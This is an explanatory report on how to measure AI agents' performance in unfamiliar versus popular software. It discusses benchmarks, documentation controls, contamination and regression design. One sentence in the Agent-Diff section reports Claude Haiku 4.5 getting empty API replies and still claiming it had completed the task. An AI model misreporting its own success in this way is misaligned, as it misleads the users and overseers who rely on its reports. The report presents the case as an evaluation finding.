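Scores also depend on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak was 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and its learning gain rose from 14.5 to 22.2. Kimi K3 peaked at 68.5 in OpenCode, so GPT-5.6 Sol would rank well below it using the OpenCode result but above it using the Codex result. *Learn2Play Bench* also concludes that OpenCode outperforms simpler ways of managing memory when the model is the same. This holds for the two stronger models in the comparison, but GPT-5 Mini had a lower peak and mean in OpenCode than with any other method, including the one that kept no memory between attempts.

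### How new is a new game?

A model that has never seen a particular game may still know its genre. ARC Prize describes one of its games as maze-like, with guards and moving patrols, a design that anyone who has played a few video games would recognise. *Learn2Play Bench* includes games about escaping a dungeon and combining ingredients. Even without knowing the rules, the agent knows that mazes have exits and that it is useful to record recipes.

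Because agents are already familiar with the genre, these games measure how well they adapt that knowledge to new rules rather than how well they learn from nothing. This isn't necessarily a fault in the test. The human players had the same familiarity, and an agent would bring similar general knowledge to a new accounting program.

Producing more games doesn't solve this by itself. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language in which a short script defines a game's objects and rules, so evaluators can create new games quickly. But many of its 118 games imitate existing arcade games, and the test explains the rules to the model on every turn, so it mostly measures how well models apply rules rather than how well they discover them.

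Tests also become less novel to models after release. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from the older ARC-AGI puzzles, which represent colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention the benchmark or which colour each number represented, but the model's reasoning correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. It had evidently learned the format in training.

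Developers can go further and train a model on large numbers of similar puzzles. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. They could do the same for ARC-AGI-3, since the public games show the format. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data end before the benchmark's release scored at most 30% in the basic harness. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is higher, so its training data presumably run past the release and may include discussion of the games.

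The score of a model trained on imitations would still have some meaning, because the withheld games have different mechanics and the training could not supply their rules. The training could, however, teach the model how to explore a small grid game, for instance by trying each key once and noting what moves. Whether this counts as familiarity or skill depends on how far it transfers.

DiG-bench provides some evidence that it does transfer. This set of text games appeared in August 2026, only weeks before GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results. Its games present short strings of letters, numbers and symbols with hidden rules, and players lose lives for wrong answers. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games in the basic harness. Training on coloured grids alone would be unlikely to produce that result. However, DiG-bench, like ARC-AGI-3, consists of short puzzles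 with hidden rules.

### From small games to large obscure software

ARC Prize says that its benchmark's games have a narrow scope and format, with "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It regards GPT-6 Astra's result as real progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that the model has reached human-level general intelligence.

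Learning a large, obscure accounting package differs from learning these games. An agent can try nearly every key in an ARC-AGI-3 game within its first few moves, but the package may have hundreds of commands. Each game also introduces its main idea in an easy first level and builds on it in later levels. Business software rarely introduces its features in such a helpful order.

Feedback also differs between these games and workplace software. A move in an ARC-AGI-3 game always has the same result in the same position, so one trial can show what it does, and completing a level confirms success. An accounting package may accept an invoice posted to the wrong account without warning, and nobody may notice the mistake until the end of the year. Players can restart a level, but a company wouldn't want an agent to learn what a command like "Purge ledger" does by trying it.

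Obscure software is easier than these games in some ways. It usually has labels, error messages and perhaps a help page that a language model can read, whereas ARC-AGI-3 deliberately removes such clues. A small model that scores 3% on the games might do reasonably well in a plainly labelled application, so low scores are no better than high scores at predicting how agents will handle unfamiliar software.

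Agents that do well in small games may do worse in larger ones. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% on the small games of ARC-AGI-3 but collected at most a third of the gems in MazeBench. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms containing 100 gems, and the player has to discover how its lifts, springs and sheets of ice work. In Codex, the model had collected 23 gems after about 20,700 actions. In Schema, it had 30 at the same point and finished with 33 after 36 hours. A total of 33 is good by human standards, since the median among the top 50 human players is 29 gems, after an average of more than 65,000 actions.

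## Giving the agent the documentation

ARC-AGI-3's games come without instructions, but most obscure software has a manual or at least a help page. An evaluator can therefore run an open-book control, in which the agent attempts the same tasks with and without the documentation. If the agent fails in an obscure program because it lacks facts, the documentation should raise its score. It should help less in a popular program, where the agent already knows much of what the manual contains.

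### The four test conditions

The full design tests a popular and an obscure program, each with and without documentation. The success rates below are invented.

| | Without documentation | With documentation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular program | 80% | 82% | 2 |
| Obscure program | 40% | 65% | 25 |

Giving the agent the documentation narrows the gap between the programs from 40 points to 17. In log-odds, the gap falls by half, from about 1.8 to 0.9.

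The evaluator needs to test the agent on the popular program too, because a manual can do more than supply missing facts. For instance, it may list the steps of a job in order, which would spare the agent some planning in any program. An evaluator who tested only the obscure program would wrongly attribute the benefit of easier planning to the facts in the manual.

The documentation must also describe the program without giving away the tasks. *SkillsBench*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), tests whether written expert procedures help agents, and it rejects any procedure that contains a task's file names, special numbers or expected output. *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark of old text adventures, always gives agents the printed material that came in the game's box, but it gives them the official hint booklet in only one of two modes. The booklet for *Zork I* is closer to an answer key than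 to a manual, because it explains that the player needs the wrench to turn the bolt on the dam's control panel.

### New functions in a familiar service

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested nine models as agents on copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the project tracker Linear and the file-storage service Box. The agents wrote code to call each service's API. When given no documentation, they had only the service's name and web address and had to find the available calls by trial and error.

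Box provides a natural experiment because it introduced functions for organising files into "hubs" in July 2025, too late for most of the models to have learned about them in training. Giving the models the documentation raised their average score by 19.0 points on tasks that use hubs and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Devstral gained about 31 points on the hub tasks and nothing on the others.

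This is good evidence that documentation replaces missing knowledge, because both sets of functions belong to the same service. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The benchmark has only 48 Box tasks, and the 95% interval for the gain on hub tasks runs from about 10 to 31 points.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted one hub task without documentation, it tried to use Collections, a different Box feature. It received empty replies but still reported success. With the documentation, it called the right functions and completed the task.

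Written procedures also tend to help less where models probably know more. In *SkillsBench*, Li and colleagues found that procedures raised success rates by 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering. Success rates without procedures were similar (42.0% and 37.6%), so room for improvement doesn't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to what models learned in training, but they didn't measure that knowledge, and the science procedures may have been better. In *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which covers only software engineering, procedures barely raised the average pass rate, from 76.6% to 76.9%.

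### When documentation lowers the score

Documentation can also narrow a gap by making the agent worse at what it already knows. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) counted how often functions from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services occur in a large public collection of code, then asked models to complete a call to each one. GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 93.7% of functions with more than 100 occurrences, but for only 38.6% of those with ten or fewer.

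The researchers then added documentation found by a search that sometimes returned the wrong page. Success on rare functions rose to 47.9%, but success on common ones fell by 39 points. If that drop is also for GPT-4o, as the paper's abstract implies, the gap between common and rare functions shrank from 55 points to about 7, mainly because the model did worse on common functions. An evaluator who reported only the gap would greatly overstate how much the documentation helped.

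Even accurate documentation can distract an agent if it is about other programs. When Pysklo and colleagues supplied the documentation for all four services at once, average scores in Linear fell by 4.0 points, whereas Linear's documentation alone had raised them by 1.7.

### Less common Python libraries

In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared four less common Python libraries with the very popular Pandas. They chose libraries that were each imported by fewer than 100,000 Python files on GitHub. They also wanted good documentation with plenty of examples, so they started from lists of recommended projects. As a result, the four are far from obscure, and one of them, Polars, has 32,000 GitHub stars.

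Each task was a short piece of code with one line missing. The model saw the expected output and had to supply the line. In the open-book condition, a search program also gave it the five documentation pages that best matched the task. The table shows averages over four models (GPT-4o-mini and three open coding models). Some figures are calculated from the percentage gains in the paper.

| Library | Files that import it | Without documentation | With five pages |
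|---|---|---|---|
| Polars | 42,800 | 18% | 59% |
| Ibis | 14,800 | 19% | 57% |
| GeoPandas | 84,500 | 22% | 63% |
| Ivy | 30,500 | 41% | 76% |
| Pandas | 5.4 million | 56% | 80% |

The paper's headline gain of 83–220% is relative, so the rise from 18% to 59% in Polars counts as 220%. Documentation closed about half the average gap between the four less common libraries and Pandas, reducing it from 31 percentage points to 16.

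Among the less common libraries, the number of files that import a library predicts the scores poorly. Models did far better in Ivy than in GeoPandas, although fewer files import Ivy. Ivy's functions mirror those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, two well-known machine-learning libraries, so models could apply what they knew about them.

The gains are probably too large, because the researchers made each task by removing a line from an example in the documentation, and in the main experiments the correct page still contained the full example. This also affects their finding that examples are the most useful part of a page. Deleting the examples lowered the score of the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from 66–82% to 22–39% across the four libraries, partly because the search found the right page less often. Deleting the descriptions made little difference, and deleting the parameter lists slightly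 improved the results.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran another test on 133 Ivy functions, using pages whose example differed from the task. The four models still improved, from 41–56% without documentation to 66–83% with the right page. All four did even better without the example, because they had often copied details from it that didn't fit the task. A fifth model, trained to reason before answering, did slightly better with the example than without it.

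Jain and colleagues found that the list of arguments was the most important part of the documentation. When a small model, StarCoder2-3B, received the right function's name and arguments, its share of valid calls rose from 41.8% to 86.8%. The full documentation page, about 13 times as long, raised it only to 88.8%. But their test checked only whether the arguments were valid, not whether the code did what the user wanted.

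### Tutorials and practice in scientific software

For graphical programs, Fu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TutorialGUI*, describe a system that turns official tutorials into instructions for agents. It has three stages:

1. A model reads the tutorials and extracts procedures, such as how to plot a function. It also writes "Knowledge Cards", which explain concepts, settings and common problems.
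2. An agent tries each procedure in the application and fills in missing steps. It discards any procedure that still doesn't work after three attempts.
3. Starting from procedures that work, the agent looks for related operations and tests those too.

When an agent later attempts a task, it receives up to two procedures and one card. Fu and colleagues tested this on 169 tasks in six scientific applications, including the molecular viewer ChimeraX and the mapping program GRASS GIS. Success rates rose by an average of 19.45 percentage points across three models. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 19.9% to 48.2%, Kimi-K2.5's from 9.2% to 24.3%, and Qwen3.8-Max's from 30.4% to 45.3%.

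That gain combines the tutorials' text with what the system learned by working in the applications. Results for GPT-5.5 allow a rough separation.

| What GPT-5.5 received | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.9% |
| Passages retrieved from the tutorials | 24.6% |
| Cards and untested procedures | 25.9% |
| Cards and tested procedures from the tutorials | 29.9% |
| Cards alone | 32.4% |
| Cards and tested procedures, including those found by exploring | 48.2% |

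Retrieved passages raised the score by about 5 points, and cards alone raised it by about 12. The cards also come straight from the tutorials, so the tutorial text seems to account for 5 to 12 of the 28 points. Practice in the applications seems to account for most of the rest.

Adding procedures taken from the tutorials to the cards apparently lowered GPT-5.5's scores, even when the system had tested the procedures. In GRASS GIS, the model scored 31% with cards alone, 7% with untested procedures added and 9% with tested ones. The paper doesn't explain why, but the procedures may have covered too few of the tasks, so that GPT-5.5 followed ones that didn't quite fit.

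Text and practice are also hard to separate completely, because the exploring agent, Qwen3.8-Max, consulted the tutorials for ideas. It practiced and wrote down the results for GPT-5.5, which did no practice itself. GPT-5.5 was therefore still working from documentation, though this was better than the official tutorials.

*TutorialGUI* doesn't include a popular application, so it can't show that the agents gained because the software was unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity may not be the reason, since Liu and colleagues found that exploration helped about as much in GIMP as in an editor that no model had seen.

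Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, provide some evidence about popular software. They gave agents a tutorial for each of 360 OSWorld tasks. With a limit of 15 steps, Qwen3.8-27B improved only from 57.4% to 60.7%, but the weaker Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 29.0% to 40.6%. The weaker model may have known less about the software, or it may have used the tutorials as ready-made plans, since 69% of them were written by a model that had seen the task and its starting screen.

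These figures can't substitute for the missing half of Fu and colleagues' experiment, because the agents and the type of tutorial differ. Completing the experiment would require testing the same system with the same agents in both kinds of software.

### Exploration without a manual

Even without a manual, an agent can learn about a program by exploring it before a task, but the benefit varies. *Not All Graphs Are Maps* (2026) gave a phone agent a record of earlier exploration, and the agent completed 33 of 84 tasks, compared with 28 without the record. The difference could easily be due to chance.

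*GUI-Xplore* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) supplied recordings of someone exploring an app, averaging more than 20 minutes each. The system did about 10% better than existing methods in unfamiliar apps. However, the test used multiple-choice questions, and the knowing-doing gap in NetHack suggests that a system that answers better may not operate the app better.

Notes from exploration can also be wrong. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) describes training an agent to decide whether to follow each note fully, partly or not at all. In *SkillsBench*, three agents wrote their own guides before each task and then scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no guide, partly because some guides were confidently wrong and partly because the agents sometimes never found the guides they had written.

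### Private libraries

A company's internal library is a natural test of unfamiliar software because its code and documentation are rarely in public training data. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two public libraries from 2024, ndonnx and numba-cuda, as substitutes for internal libraries, and chose models that were unlikely to have trained on the tested versions.

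To rule out search errors, they gave each model descriptions of exactly the functions that the task required. DeepSeek-V3's first-attempt success rate rose from 27% to 38% with ndonnx and from 30% to 39% with numba-cuda, so most tasks remained unsolved. Models scored above zero without documentation partly because they could solve some tasks without using the library.

Some of the errors contradicted the documentation the model had been given. One description stated that `multiply` needs at least one ndonnx array, and another explained how to create one. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B multiplied the raw input without converting it to an ndonnx array. It also called `where` with one argument, although the description listed three.

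*Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three other models on the same two sets of tasks. With the right descriptions, success rates rose from 12–35% to 45–56% for ndonnx, but only from 26–53% to 27–57% for numba-cuda. The numba-cuda tasks already contained strong hints about what kind of code to write, so larger models could solve some of them from general knowledge.

The errors in this study had several causes. One model used Python's `len()` to measure an ndonnx array, which the library doesn't allow, but the descriptions it received did not rule this out. In another case, the model used a sum where the task required a mean, which is a reasoning error that would be wrong in any library.

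Li and colleagues' system runs the model's code, records what worked and what failed, and gives the model those notes on later tasks. It raised success by an average of 18.4 points over methods that only retrieve documentation. The system also stores successful code, so some of that gain may come from reusing solutions to similar tasks.

These results probably understate what current agents can do with documentation. Most of the models are from 2024 or 2025, and in the tests with supplied descriptions they wrote code without running it. Calling `where` with one argument raises an error that lists the two missing arguments, so an agent that tested its code, as Willison's did, could fix the mistake.

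### What the remaining gap can mean

In the invented example, the agent still does 17 points worse in the obscure program even with the documentation. Missing knowledge may still explain part of this gap, because manuals are incomplete. Fu and colleagues note that tutorials written for people may leave out intermediate steps or assume that the program is already in a particular state.

Manuals also tend to lack the practical knowledge that people exchange in forums, such as what an error message usually means or which setting to avoid. A model may have learned years of such advice about a popular program, so giving it the manual for an obscure one doesn't give it equal knowledge of both. Adding forum posts may not solve this. *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that writes documentation from posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site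 for programmers. The system was less accurate for less popular functions because fewer people had discussed them.

An agent may have the right information and still fail to find or use it in a long text. In Chen and colleagues' study, models solved 57% of Ibis tasks when given five pages found by a search, and 74% when given only the right page. For Pandas tasks, the same change raised the success rate from 80% to 91%. Some of the gap arose because the search missed the right page, but models also chose the wrong function from the pages they had.

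Alternatively, the obscure program may be harder. In Lean 4, which checks mathematical proofs, *TutorialGUI* raised GPT-5.5's success rate only from 3.8% to 7.7%, perhaps because knowing how to use the software isn't enough to find a proof. Some tasks also depend on information that no manual contains. *Learn from Move* (2026) distinguishes tasks that an agent can solve using prior knowledge and what it sees from tasks where it must act to get the information it needs, for instance by moving the cursor and watching how an object rotates.

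### Using a manual is a skill

Learning from a manual is part of general agent skill, so giving agents documentation doesn't remove differences in skill between them. Suppose two agents know nothing about a program, and its manual raises one agent's score by 25 points and the other's by 5. Both lacked the same knowledge, so the first gained more because it made better use of the manual. Similarly, written advice barely helped the weaker agents write Brainfuck programs, because they couldn't turn it into working code.

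*CL-bench* (2026) tests this ability directly, with 1,899 tasks that require a model to learn something new from a supplied text. The best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Newer models may do much better, but the result shows that a model can have the necessary text and still fail to apply it. A small gain from documentation can therefore mean that the agent already knew the program or that it couldn't use the manual. Quizzing the agent about the program without the manual would help distinguish the two.

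If the agent can search the web during the test, its score also depends on how well it searches and on what other people have published, and it may find solutions to the test tasks themselves. Web search also favors popular programs. Nguyen and colleagues searched Google and found working tutorials for 110 of the 360 OSWorld tasks, but none for the 169 tasks in scientific software. Web access could therefore widen the gap between popular and obscure programs, whereas supplying a manual would narrow it.

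## Planning and reporting an evaluation that separates knowledge from skill

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much lower two agents score in obscure business software than in popular business software, and how much of that gap comes from missing knowledge. Quizzes, matched tasks and manuals each give part of the answer. Before running any agent, the evaluator has to plan how to combine them, because statistical adjustment can't replace data from programs that nobody tested.

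### Deciding what the result should show

The same scores can support some conclusions more reliably than others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the reliability of nine agent benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences in score come entirely from lasting differences between the agents or models being compared. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, each a model in a particular harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models, which should hold across harnesses. Absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

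The evaluator should write down whether the claim is about an agent or a model, whether it is about a ranking or a success rate, and whether it covers one program, a population of programs, or programs that the model doesn't know.

### Sampling programs by popularity

To make a claim about business software in general, an evaluator needs a list of business programs to sample from, such as a software directory, and a rule for which programs count as business software. The evaluator can sort the list by number of users, divide it into bands, and draw the same number of programs at random from each band. Picking whatever is easy to install and check would probably favour programs that benchmark makers, and therefore AI developers, already use.

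Using equal numbers of tasks in each popularity band makes the bands easier to compare but distorts the overall average. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks in popular programs and 40% in obscure ones, the plain average is 60%. If people spend a fifth of their working hours in obscure programs and the rest in popular ones, the average weighted by hours is 72%.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* instead chose its new apps for the variety of their interfaces. That suits a test of whether agents can handle varied interfaces, but the average result on those apps doesn't estimate the average result on the apps people use.

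The evaluator should also record which programs were excluded and why. AnyAppBench excluded a pairing of task and app if the app lacked the required function or if software couldn't check the task in the same way as on other apps. If obscure programs fail such requirements more often, the ones that remain will be unusually easy to automate, and the measured gap between popular and obscure software will be too small.

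Evaluators should use popularity only to choose the programs. For the analysis, they should quiz each model about each program, because two models may know different amounts about the same program.

### Matching tasks and choosing human testers

Each pair of tasks, one in a popular program and one in an obscure program, should share a goal and a success condition, and ideally take a similar number of steps and a similar amount of human time. The evaluator could write more tasks than they need, have people attempt them all, and keep the pairs with similar step counts and times. But if obscure programs really do take more steps to total an invoice, keeping only these pairs removes from the result a difficulty that users would face. The evaluator could therefore report the performance gap between popular and obscure programs for all pairs as well as for the closely matched ones.

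Human completion times depend heavily on who is timed. Suppose a bookkeeper who uses an accounting package every day can correct a misposted invoice in 5 minutes, a first-time user needs 40, and an agent takes 15. The bookkeeper's time is the right comparison for an employer deciding whether to give the work to the agent. For a claim about learning unfamiliar software, the right comparison is the first-time user's time, and the agent does well against it.

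Human familiarity can also bias the matching of programs by difficulty. Most office workers have used Excel and almost none have used an obscure rival, so they will finish tasks faster in Excel even if the two programs are equally hard to learn. If an evaluator treats those times as a measure of difficulty, adjusting for the difference will remove part of the effect of the agent's prior knowledge, which the study was meant to find.

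The evaluator can recruit people who have used neither program, though people who have never used Excel may be hard to find and unusual in other ways. The evaluator can also give people the same amount of training in both programs, but an hour of practice does little to offset ten years of using Excel. At a minimum, the evaluator should ask testers how much they have used each program and publish times for experienced and new users separately.

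### Fixing the harness, web access and documentation

Every agent should have the same step limit and the same access to the web and documentation for both popular and obscure programs. Running the tasks with and without the manual adds an open-book control.

Choosing the harness is harder. Hardy and colleagues estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves scientific code. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

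*Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for coding benchmarks. It predicts an agent's ability by adding one number for the model to one for the harness, and its predictions worked very well for held-out combinations of the two. If abilities add up this way, changing the harness would shift every model's ability by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. That may be roughly true for coding but not for web navigation.

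A single harness is enough for a claim about agents that use it. For a claim about models, the evaluator should run at least some of the tasks in a second harness and check whether the gap between popular and obscure programs stays about the same. Both harnesses should let the model keep its notes and earlier reasoning, because a model that loses them while using a program it has never seen can't fall back on its training.

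### A statistical model

The evaluator now has a pass or fail for every attempt, a quiz score for every model and program, and a human time for every task. A regression can estimate how success varies with each of these while holding the others fixed:

log-odds of success = *a* + *bF* + *cT* + *dFT* + program effect + task effect

*F* is the model's familiarity with the program, from 0 (no better than guessing on the quiz) to 1 (full marks). *T* measures human difficulty as the number of times the task's length doubles from ten minutes, so a 40-minute task has a *T* of 2. Each agent has its own *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

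- *a* is the agent's log-odds of success on a ten-minute task in a program that its model knows nothing about. It is the closest of the four to general agent skill.
- *b* is how much full familiarity adds on a ten-minute task.
- *c* is the change each time the human time doubles, in an unknown program. It is normally negative.
- *d* shows whether familiarity matters more in longer tasks (positive) or in shorter ones (negative).

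Suppose that for one agent *a* is 0, *b* is 2, *c* is −0.5 and *d* is 0.3. If we ignore the last two terms, the agent succeeds on 50% of ten-minute tasks in a program it doesn't know and 88% in one it knows fully. On 40-minute tasks, it succeeds 27% of the time in the unknown program and 83% in the known one.

The program effect is a random effect: the regression treats each program's value as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. It captures whatever makes one program easier than another for all agents, beyond familiarity and human time. Without it, the regression would treat 700 attempts in ten programs as independent, and its intervals would be far too narrow. The task effect does the same for tasks. The evaluator should also add a random effect for each pairing of agent and program, since a program's interface may suit one agent better than others.

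Researchers already use statistical models of this kind. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well LLMs discover hidden rules, fits a small one to 1,200 games played by 12 LLMs. It relates success to how the LLM tests its guesses and whether it received a wrong answer from its opponent. Hardy and colleagues fit a larger one to almost 30,000 attempts by agents, with random effects for tasks, LLMs, harnesses and their combinations. Neither statistical model includes familiarity with a program.

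Some of the best evidence about *b* comes from programs that one model knows better than another does. A program's difficulty is the same for both models, so it can't explain why the better-informed model has a larger advantage there than on other programs. This only works if the quiz results vary enough. If a stronger model knows more about every program, its knowledge and skill rise together and the regression can't separate them. A quiz with few questions also makes *b* look smaller than it is, because its scores contain more random error.

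The regression also can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effects of other factors correlated with it. If developers trained a model in a replica of a program, the training may have improved both its quiz score and its practical skill, and *b* will combine the effects of knowledge and skill.

### When every popular program is also easier

Suppose people take about 5 minutes on every task in the popular programs and about 40 minutes on every task in the obscure ones, and agents do better in the popular programs. That could be because agents know those programs or because the tasks are shorter. The data can't show which, because they include no long tasks in popular programs or short tasks in obscure ones. Statistical software may still estimate the effect of familiarity, but the estimate will depend on the assumption that log-odds fall linearly with *T*.

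Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ran into this problem when they tried to measure contamination by comparing models that could have trained on a benchmark with models too old to have done so, adjusting for ability. In a set of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no unexposed models. In a set of 69, the only unexposed models were a few old, weak ones, which can't be used to estimate how a strong unexposed model would have done. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the estimated effect of exposure was +1.72 in log-odds when they weighted all questions equally and −0.78 when they gave more weight to the more precise estimates. The estimate became stable, at +0.25, only when they used a benchmark whose release date left exposed and unexposed models of similar ability.

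An evaluator of agents can avoid confusing familiarity with ease of use by including popular programs that are hard to use, such as Blender, and obscure ones that are simple, with as few as five buttons. Plotting each program's familiarity against the time people need to use it, before running the agents, would show whether the popular and obscure programs overlap in difficulty. If they don't, the evaluator needs to add programs, because a more complex regression won't fix the problem.

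The alternative is to change one program instead of comparing two. Xiao and Cheng compared each question with a paraphrase that tested the same skill. The original wording gave an advantage of about 19 percentage points to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions, but none to models trained only on legitimate practice material. The paraphrases of one benchmark, HellaSwag, were harder for all models, and even clean models, which had not been trained on the test questions, scored about 21 points lower on them. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the gap for a clean model. A study of disguised games can similarly subtract the loss for people who have never played the games.

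Across 47 public models, rankings on the original and paraphrased questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. Contamination had raised scores fairly evenly. Familiarity with programs could also raise scores fairly evenly, in which case rankings from popular software would be more reliable than success rates. This result doesn't establish that, because a paraphrase removes only the benefit of having seen the exact question. The models are also old, from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and they answered questions instead of operating software.

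### Differential item functioning

School examiners have a related problem. A mathematics question about baseball statistics may be easier for American pupils than for British pupils who are equally good at mathematics. Test theorists say an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when two groups of equal ability have different chances of passing it.

The usual check is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which applies it to a safety benchmark, describes it as sorting models into ability bands and asking, within each band, whether one group passes an item more often than the other. Here is an invented example for one task in Salesforce, comparing models that did well on a Salesforce quiz with models that did badly:

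| Ability band | Passed, high quiz score | Passed, low quiz score | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3.5 |
| Higher | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 3.9 |

The procedure combines the bands into a single odds ratio, here about 3.6. A ratio of 1 means that the task is equally hard for both groups at a given ability. An evaluator who checks hundreds of tasks will find some large ratios by chance, so *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* simulates 5,000 sets of results without DIF to see how large a ratio chance alone can produce.

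Differential item functioning (DIF) is common among language models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compares models from the Llama family with three other families on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and finds moderate or large DIF in 30–45% of the questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares English with other languages. On average, 48% of questions in a translated mathematics test and 32% in MMLU functioned differently, and the MMLU share for Swahili was 69%. Models are trained on far less Swahili than English, so the high share looks like an effect of familiarity, but poor translations would have a similar effect.

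Finding DIF in an item shows that it favours one group, but not why. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, mapped which of 5,761 reasoning questions favoured which of 1,348 models. Questions from a navigation task split into two clusters according to whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". When the researchers left out the estimated effect of such answer categories, two models whose totals differed by only 14 questions moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking. An evaluator could easily have mistaken this answer effect for a difference in knowledge.

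*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) describes two sensible precautions. The researchers split the models into two halves and looked for effects that appeared in both. Annotators then compared 250 of the affected questions with similar unaffected ones, without knowing which were which.

None of these studies tests for DIF between agents in different programs, which would be difficult for two reasons. First, agent benchmarks have few test-takers. The MMLU comparison had 319 models in the Llama group alone, while the nine agent benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied had between 13 and 34 models each. Second, the procedure has to estimate ability from the same kind of test. If nearly every program in the test is popular, a model that knows popular software will get a high ability estimate, and none of the popular programs will seem to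 give it an advantage. The ability bands should therefore be based on programs that none of the models knows, such as ones written for the test.

### How many programs?

Success rates vary a lot between programs, even within a popularity band. For a typical agent in AnyAppBench, the standard deviation between new apps was 20 to 37 points. Take 30 points as a working figure. If the evaluator tests *n* popular programs and *n* obscure ones, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

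√(30² / *n* + 30² / *n*)

With ten programs in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference between groups is about 13 points. The 95% interval extends about 26 points either way, so an observed drop of 20 points would be compatible with no drop. An interval of plus or minus 10 points requires 2 × 30² × (1.96 / 10)², or about 70 programs in each group. With a standard deviation of 20 points it would require 31, and with 37 points it would require 106.

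This assumes that the evaluator knows each program's success rate exactly. Having a limited number of tasks per program adds some error, but usually not much. The table shows three ways to allocate 700 attempts within each group, with one attempt per task and an overall success rate of about 50%.

| Programs in each group | Tasks in each program | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
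| 10 | 70 | 13.6 points | ±27 points |
| 35 | 20 | 7.5 points | ±15 points |
| 70 | 10 | 5.5 points | ±11 points |

With ten programs in each group, even a million tasks would leave the standard error above 13 points. Running the same tasks again helps even less. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 of the tasks every time and solved 10 every time, so one run would have given the same result as eight for nearly three quarters of them. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that, in general, extra attempts reduce the variation within a task but not between tasks.

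Repeated runs are useful for the narrower purpose of comparing two agents on a fixed set of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points typically takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. An improvement detected this way might still not carry over to other tasks. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which has agents program inside a game engine, gives every model 16 attempts at each of 84 tasks. Even with that many attempts, it can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more between a typical pair of models once uncertainty from the choice of tasks is included.

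The same researchers checked whether tasks set in the same game world tended to succeed or fail together, and found no sign of it. However, all 11 worlds run in one engine, so they differ far less than separate programs do, and an agent that has learned the engine has learned much of what it needs for all of them.

An evaluator can account for the choice of programs in the confidence intervals without fitting a regression. *BountyBench* (2025), a cybersecurity benchmark built on 25 open-source repositories, redraws the repositories at random, with repeats allowed, and then redraws the tasks within each one. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on which repositories the researchers picked. The same method can be used for programs, though it works poorly with fewer than about ten.

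Hardy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about harnesses and benchmarks. Adding unlimited similar tasks to any one of their nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

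Testing 140 programs is a lot of work, since each needs its own tasks and checks. Pairing each popular program with an obscure one of the same type can reduce the number. For example, comparing a popular calendar with an obscure one cancels out whatever makes calendars hard in general. If success rates within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, about 35 pairs would give the same ±10 points. Evaluators could estimate that correlation from AnyAppBench, but for desktop software they would have to run a pilot.

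### Epoch AI's test on its own work

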